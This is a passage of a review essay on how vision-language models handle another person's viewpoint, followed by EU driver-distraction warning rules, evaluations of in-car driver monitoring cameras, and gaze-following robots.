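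o4-mini was asked what the symbol looked like to the person. It answered correctly most often when the person faced the opposite way (57 per cent) and least often at intermediate angles (about 30 per cent). Prunty and colleagues suggest that it used a shortcut, such as turning a 6 into a 9 whenever the views were opposite. People take longer on this task as the angle grows, but remain accurate.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 models a card with characters on it and a toy monkey on the far side, and asked what the monkey saw. Only 9 per cent of answers were correct, where guessing would give 25 per cent, and 76 per cent repeated the characters as they appeared from the camera's position. In a separate test, 24 models recognised 90 per cent of the time that the monkey's view was different, but rotated the characters correctly only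 26 per cent of the time. The researchers argue that models have both skills but can't combine them. But rotation accuracy was barely above chance, so most models seem to lack that skill.

The answer key is also questionable. For a card showing "81", the correct answer was "18", which is what someone on the opposite side would see if the card lay flat. But the paper describes the card as upright with the monkey facing its back, so the monkey would see no writing.

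### Using another person's view

Knowing what someone can see is useful mainly for working out what they mean or will do. Psychologists study this with the Director Task, in which a "director" asks for one of a set of objects, some of which the director can't see. If the director asks for the topmost star and the highest one is behind a barrier, the right choice is the highest star the director can see. In Prunty and colleagues' version, o3 was right 97 per cent of the time when no hidden object fitted the request, but only 37 per cent when one did. Models made similar mistakes when the scene was given as text instead of a picture, so poor vision can't be the only cause.

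A wrong choice doesn't always mean that a model has failed to take account of the director's view. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) hid the largest of several blocks from a director who said "move the largest block". They ran the task with and without first asking the model which blocks the director could see. Models usually answered this question correctly, but asking it raised the share of replies in which six GPT models chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points. Without the question, five of the six chose that block in at most 7 per cent of replies.

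Guo and colleagues think that the preliminary question changed how the models interpreted the request. After answering a question about the director's view, the models may have taken "the largest block" to mean the largest in their own view. The effect was smaller when the final question was which block the director wanted moved, rather than which block the model would move. When the instructions stated that the director neither knew about nor meant the hidden block, the models reported the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block in fewer than 1 per cent of replies. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies even with the preliminary question, though Guo and colleagues did not test it without one.

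This explanation fits o3's mistakes less well, because Prunty and colleagues had told the models that the person could see the item they were asking for, which should have ruled out the hidden objects.

*SpatialToM* (Yin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of recent models. It contains 1,172 questions about two agents moving through simulated homes. A VLM sees what one agent sees and must work out what the other has seen, believes or will do.

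| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the other agent can see | 82% | 75% | 53% |
| Which object it never saw at several moments | 63% | 57% | 43% |
| What it has seen, and in what order | 42% | 61% | 36% |
| What it believes after an object moves | 43% | 23% | 20% |

To find out how many mistakes came from misreading the images, Yin and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a written record of where everything was and how the agents moved. On a sample of 280 questions, its overall accuracy rose from 61 to 87 per cent. Its score for judging what was visible rose from 75 to 95 per cent, so misreading the images had caused most of those errors. Its score on questions about beliefs after an object had moved rose from 25 to only 45 per cent. Astra often gave a definite answer when the other agent could not have known which of several identical objects had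 moved.

A program determines the correct answers by calculating what was in each agent's view and applying fixed rules about what the agent then knows. A high score would therefore show that a model can track and remember lines of sight, but not that it can tell what an agent noticed.

Yin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-6 uses such judgements without being asked for them. In a pair of videos, two agents each had to collect one of two objects, kept in separate cabinets, without communicating. When asked directly, GPT-6 correctly predicted where the partner would go in each video. When it planned its own agent's move, it chose the same cabinet both times, which in one video was also the partner's choice. A model choosing at random would pick the same cabinet twice in half of such pairs, so showing that GPT-6 regularly fails to use its predictions about a partner would take many more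 videos.

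## Attention modelling in cars and robots

Since July 2026, the European Union has required every new car registered there to have a system that warns distracted drivers. n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that even data protection advocates are satisfied with the cameras, but testers find the beeping annoying. A benchmark can show how often a system finds the right gaze target, but on the road it also matters how often drivers get warnings they don't need, whether they switch the system off, and whether fewer of them crash.

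### From a camera to a warning

Most of these systems use a small camera facing the driver, often with infrared light so that it works at night. Yang, Ridgeway and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring*, review the methods behind them. A typical system has five steps:

1. It finds the driver's face in each video frame.
2. It locates landmarks on the face and uses their arrangement to calculate which way the head is turned.
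3. It finds the pupils and combines their position with the head's angle.
4. It assigns the result to a zone, such as the road, a mirror, the instrument panel or the driver's lap.
5. It times how long the gaze stays in a zone that counts as distraction, and gives a warning when the time runs out.

One system that Yang and colleagues describe sorted gaze into six zones with 91.4 per cent accuracy, on 1.8 million frames from 50 people. Another used seven zones and was 80.5 per cent accurate for 13 people wearing various glasses in different kinds of light. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but glasses, hats, vibration and rapid changes in light make the task harder.

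In other ways, the task is easier than finding what Ruth is looking at in a photograph of a café. The layout of a car is fixed and the zones are large, so the system doesn't have to distinguish a phone from a cup. It also doesn't have to determine whether a driver facing forwards is looking at a lorry, a billboard or nothing in particular, because a system that uses only these zones counts all three as watching the road.

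### The European rule

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 13 July 2023 gives the dates for distraction warnings: 7 July 2024 for new types of vehicle and 7 July 2026 for all new vehicles. It covers vans, lorries and buses as well as cars. The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which divide what the driver can see into three areas:

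- Area 1 is the roof and the parts of the cabin more than 55° to either side.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10° around them.
- Area 3 is everything more than 30° below the driver's eye level that is not in the other two areas, although manufacturers may extend it.

Only a long look into Area 3 has to trigger a warning. The time limit depends on speed, and the last column shows how far the car would travel before the warning:

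| Speed | Time limit | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 metres |
| 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 82 metres |
| 50 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 49 metres |
| 130 km/h | 3.5 seconds | 126 metres |

Manufacturers can add up to 1.5 seconds in conditions they have declared difficult for the system. Drivers can switch off the warnings, but they come back on the next time someone starts the car.

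The rule's stated purpose is to detect when "visual attention" is not on driving, but the measure it uses is gaze in one direction. A driver could stare at a house through the side window for ten seconds without triggering a compulsory warning. He could also spend three-quarters of the journey looking at a phone in his lap without hearing a warning, by repeatedly looking down for three seconds and up for one, as long as the manufacturer counts one second as a real return to the road.

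The Commission says it limited the rule to long visual distraction because the technology was immature. It intends to adopt further requirements by July 2027, which may cover repeated short looks and cognitive distraction, when the driver's mind is on something else. Manufacturers may already use extra information to detect cognitive distraction, but they don't have to. In March 2026, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation based on the rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2025).

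To get a vehicle approved, a manufacturer must pass a test in which a driver stares at points such as a knee, the gear lever and the touchscreen. The car's warning system fails if it repeatedly misses one of these looks. By default, the test driver has no glasses, hat, mask or beard, though manufacturers must separately supply evidence from a representative range of drivers. The rule requires manufacturers to minimise false warnings, but the test doesn't count them, so a system that gave an unnecessary warning every few minutes could pass.

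### False warnings and missed lapses

For *Driver monitoring systems 2025* (2025), the British magazine What Car? drove each of six new cars twice round a ten-mile route. The driver concentrated on the road on the first lap and looked away for up to five seconds at a time on the second.

Four cars gave no false warnings on the first lap. The MG HS gave two and the Leapmotor C10 gave three. Two of these five came when the driver glanced to the side before a manoeuvre or a junction, as a careful driver should. Another two came when the driver was reading a different warning on the instrument panel. On the second lap, the Leapmotor gave no warning when the driver looked down at their lap for three seconds, but it may have been within the rules because the legal limit is 3.5 seconds. The test shows that systems vary a good deal, but one lap of each kind per car is too few to give reliable error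 rates.

Even an accurate system can give mostly unnecessary warnings, because drivers look away for good reasons far more often than for bad ones. In an invented example, a driver looks away from the road 100 times in an hour when it is necessary and twice when it is dangerous. A system that responds to 95 per cent of the dangerous looks and 5 per cent of the necessary ones will give about 1.9 useful warnings and 5 unnecessary ones.

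*Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025) is the largest survey of drivers' experiences. It covers 3,475 owners and was carried out for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. DriverFocus is a camera system that Subaru introduced in the United States on its 2019 Forester. To reduce false warnings, it turns off distraction warnings while the driver is indicating or reversing. It may also warn sooner if there is an obstacle ahead.

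Almost all the owners who used the system had received a distraction warning in the previous month. Of those who had ever received one, 43 per cent felt that most or all of their warnings had come when they were not distracted. When the researchers asked what they had been doing at such times, the most common answer was changing lanes, at 52 per cent, perhaps because many drivers don't indicate. But 37 per cent mentioned adjusting or looking at the navigation, radio or heating, and Cox and colleagues reasonably count these as correct warnings. Other warnings seem to have been mistaken. Among 595 drivers who had received warnings but said they had rarely or never been looking away, 31 per cent had been shifting in their seats and 13 per cent touching their face or head, which may have hidden their eyes from the camera.

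Only 9 per cent of users recalled a time when the system could have warned them but didn't. This figure counts only drivers who remembered a miss, and someone lost in thought is unlikely to notice that a warning should have come. It therefore may not show a low rate of missed lapses, as Cox and colleagues take it to. The sample was also unusual, since only 1.7 per cent of the owners Subaru invited completed the survey, and 69 per cent of those were over 60.

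Cameras are much better at detecting distraction than the older method of checking whether the driver's hands are moving the steering wheel. The American motoring organisation AAA (2022) tested both methods on a highway in four partly self-driving cars. Crawford County Now reports that when the driver was looking down, the camera systems gave an alert about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel systems. The steering-wheel systems allowed up to 5.65 minutes of continuous distraction, enough for a car at 65 miles an hour to travel about six miles.

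### Looking without seeing

Crash investigators use the phrase "looked but failed to see" for cases where a driver looks towards a hazard but doesn't notice it. Typically, a driver waiting at a junction turns towards an approaching motorcycle, then pulls out in front of it. A cabin camera would detect no lapse, because his head turned the correct way, his eyes pointed through the window and he didn't look down.

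Some of these drivers may never have looked directly at the motorcycle. Their eyes could have jumped over it from one part of the road to another. A system that also had a view of the road could, in principle, detect this by checking whether the driver's gaze ever landed on the motorcycle. It would be much harder to detect that a driver had looked straight at the motorcycle without taking it in.

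Adding a view of the road should also reduce false warnings. *A Contextual Analysis of Driver-Facing and Dual-View Video Inputs for Distraction Detection* (2025) argues that a system with only a driver-facing camera can't tell a purposeful glance from a distracted one. Yang and colleagues describe the Look Both Ways dataset, which pairs images of 28 drivers' faces with images of the road. Its creators used it to train a system on where drivers look and which parts of the road are likely to draw their eyes. National Law Review (2026) reports that the American road safety regulator is planning a simulator study of monitoring systems that take context into account.

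Other signals come from the car's controls and the driver's body. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have used heart rate, breathing and the skin's electrical conductance to detect states such as fatigue and stress, but that drivers often find the sensors intrusive. These signals are also too general to show whether the driver at the junction has seen the motorcycle, because stressed and relaxed drivers alike may see it or miss it.

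The driver's response to a hazard would be better evidence. If he has noticed the motorcycle, he will probably keep his foot on the brake. If he starts to move off, he either hasn't noticed it or has misjudged its speed. By then the car may have only a second or so to prevent a crash, and braking automatically would be more useful than working out what he saw. A model of attention would help most if it could identify a lapse earlier. In the study of people reading a novel, readers stopped lingering on rare words before they noticed that their minds had wandered. A driver's eyes might become less responsive to side roads and brake lights, but the car could use this change only if it were large enough to detect in a few seconds of ordinary driving.

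### Whether warnings prevent crashes

In the Subaru survey, 19 per cent of users believed that a warning had helped them avoid a crash. They can't know what would have happened without it, so their belief is weak evidence that the warnings prevent crashes. Researchers need to compare crash rates in similar cars with and without the warnings, but no independent study appears to have done this for private cars.

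Such a study would have to be large. The Commission cites an estimate that distraction causes 10 to 30 per cent of crashes in Europe. Suppose the true figure is 20 per cent and warnings prevent a fifth of those crashes. The total number of crashes would then fall by 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If both groups of cars drove the same distance, the number of crashes needed in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall would be roughly

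2 × (2.8 / ln 0.96)² ≈ 9,400

where 2.8 comes from the usual standard for statistical significance and the chosen 80 per cent chance.

If researchers counted only the crashes that police blame on distraction, the effect would be larger relative to the total, but police miss most of these crashes. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compared police reports with data from safe-driving apps and found that the reports undercounted phone use before crashes by a factor of at least seven. Differences between drivers could also mislead researchers. Cox and colleagues suggest that the few people who never use DriverFocus may be the ones who would benefit most. If these people were already worse drivers, comparing them with people who leave the system on would make it look more effective than it is.

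Smaller road studies can still be used to answer questions that benchmarks can't, such as whether drivers change their habits in response to a warning system. The people in a benchmark's images don't react to the system. On the road, a driver who learns that it beeps after 3.5 seconds of looking down may start looking up after three. His longest looks down would get shorter, but he might look down more often.

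*TriDrive* (2026) models the driver, vehicle and road together. Fourteen people compared it on the road with a rival system, without knowing which was which. This is a good way to find out which warnings people prefer. But the recordings from both devices came to only 8.4 hours, far too little to measure crashes, and an experimenter sat beside the driver throughout, which probably discouraged the behaviour the systems are meant to catch.

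*Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025) found no industry standards for testing driver monitoring systems or validating them in real-world use, although suppliers and fleet operators interviewed for it said that camera systems had improved greatly in two or three years. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, now includes an on-road evaluation in its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026). Its technical director told What Car? that the 2026 changes would also allow it to consider whether drivers accept the systems.

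### Robots that follow a gaze

A robot could use a person's gaze to fetch what they want before they ask, or to work out which cup they mean by "that one". Unlike a car's warning system, the robot has to identify a particular object, often from across a room and while moving.

Tang and colleagues ran LookAnything on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The model used the robot's own camera to mark what three people were looking at in shopping scenes and whether they were looking at the robot. The researchers report that it followed gaze accurately both when the robot was still and when it moved. Their evidence is example images and a video, with no error rate and no comparison with another system. The trial shows that the model can run on a robot in a real room, but not how often it is right there or whether people get better help.

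Training a model to grasp and move objects doesn't seem to be enough by itself to teach it what a person is looking at. Tang and colleagues' benchmark included ten models designed for robots. Most recognised eye contact fairly well, but even the best had an average error of 0.246 at locating the point someone was looking at, more than twice LookAnything's.

The accuracy a robot needs depends on what it does with its guess. Suppose a robot identifies the correct object 77 per cent of the time, as LookAnything did on GazeHOI, and can either hand over its best guess or spend three seconds asking. If handing over the wrong object wastes 10 seconds, guessing wastes an average of 0.23 × 10 = 2.3 seconds, so the robot should guess. If the delay is 20 seconds, the average rises to 4.6 seconds and the robot should ask.

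A better robot would decide case by case, which requires detecting when its guess is doubtful. LookAnything correctly declined to answer 80.5 per cent of the benchmark's ambiguous questions, more than any general model did. That is encouraging, but a robot will also meet cases where the gaze is unclear even though the description is clear.

People also look at things they don't want. The cooks who counted backwards while making tea looked more often at irrelevant objects, and a robot that passed them everything they glanced at would be a nuisance. A useful experiment would have people cook with the same robot under three conditions: it fetches what they look at, it fetches whatever the recipe requires next, or it waits for a request. Researchers could measure how long the meal took and how often the robot brought the wrong thing. If the cooks also counted backwards, a robot that only followed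 gaze should make more mistakes, while one that detected that they were distracted should wait or ask more often.
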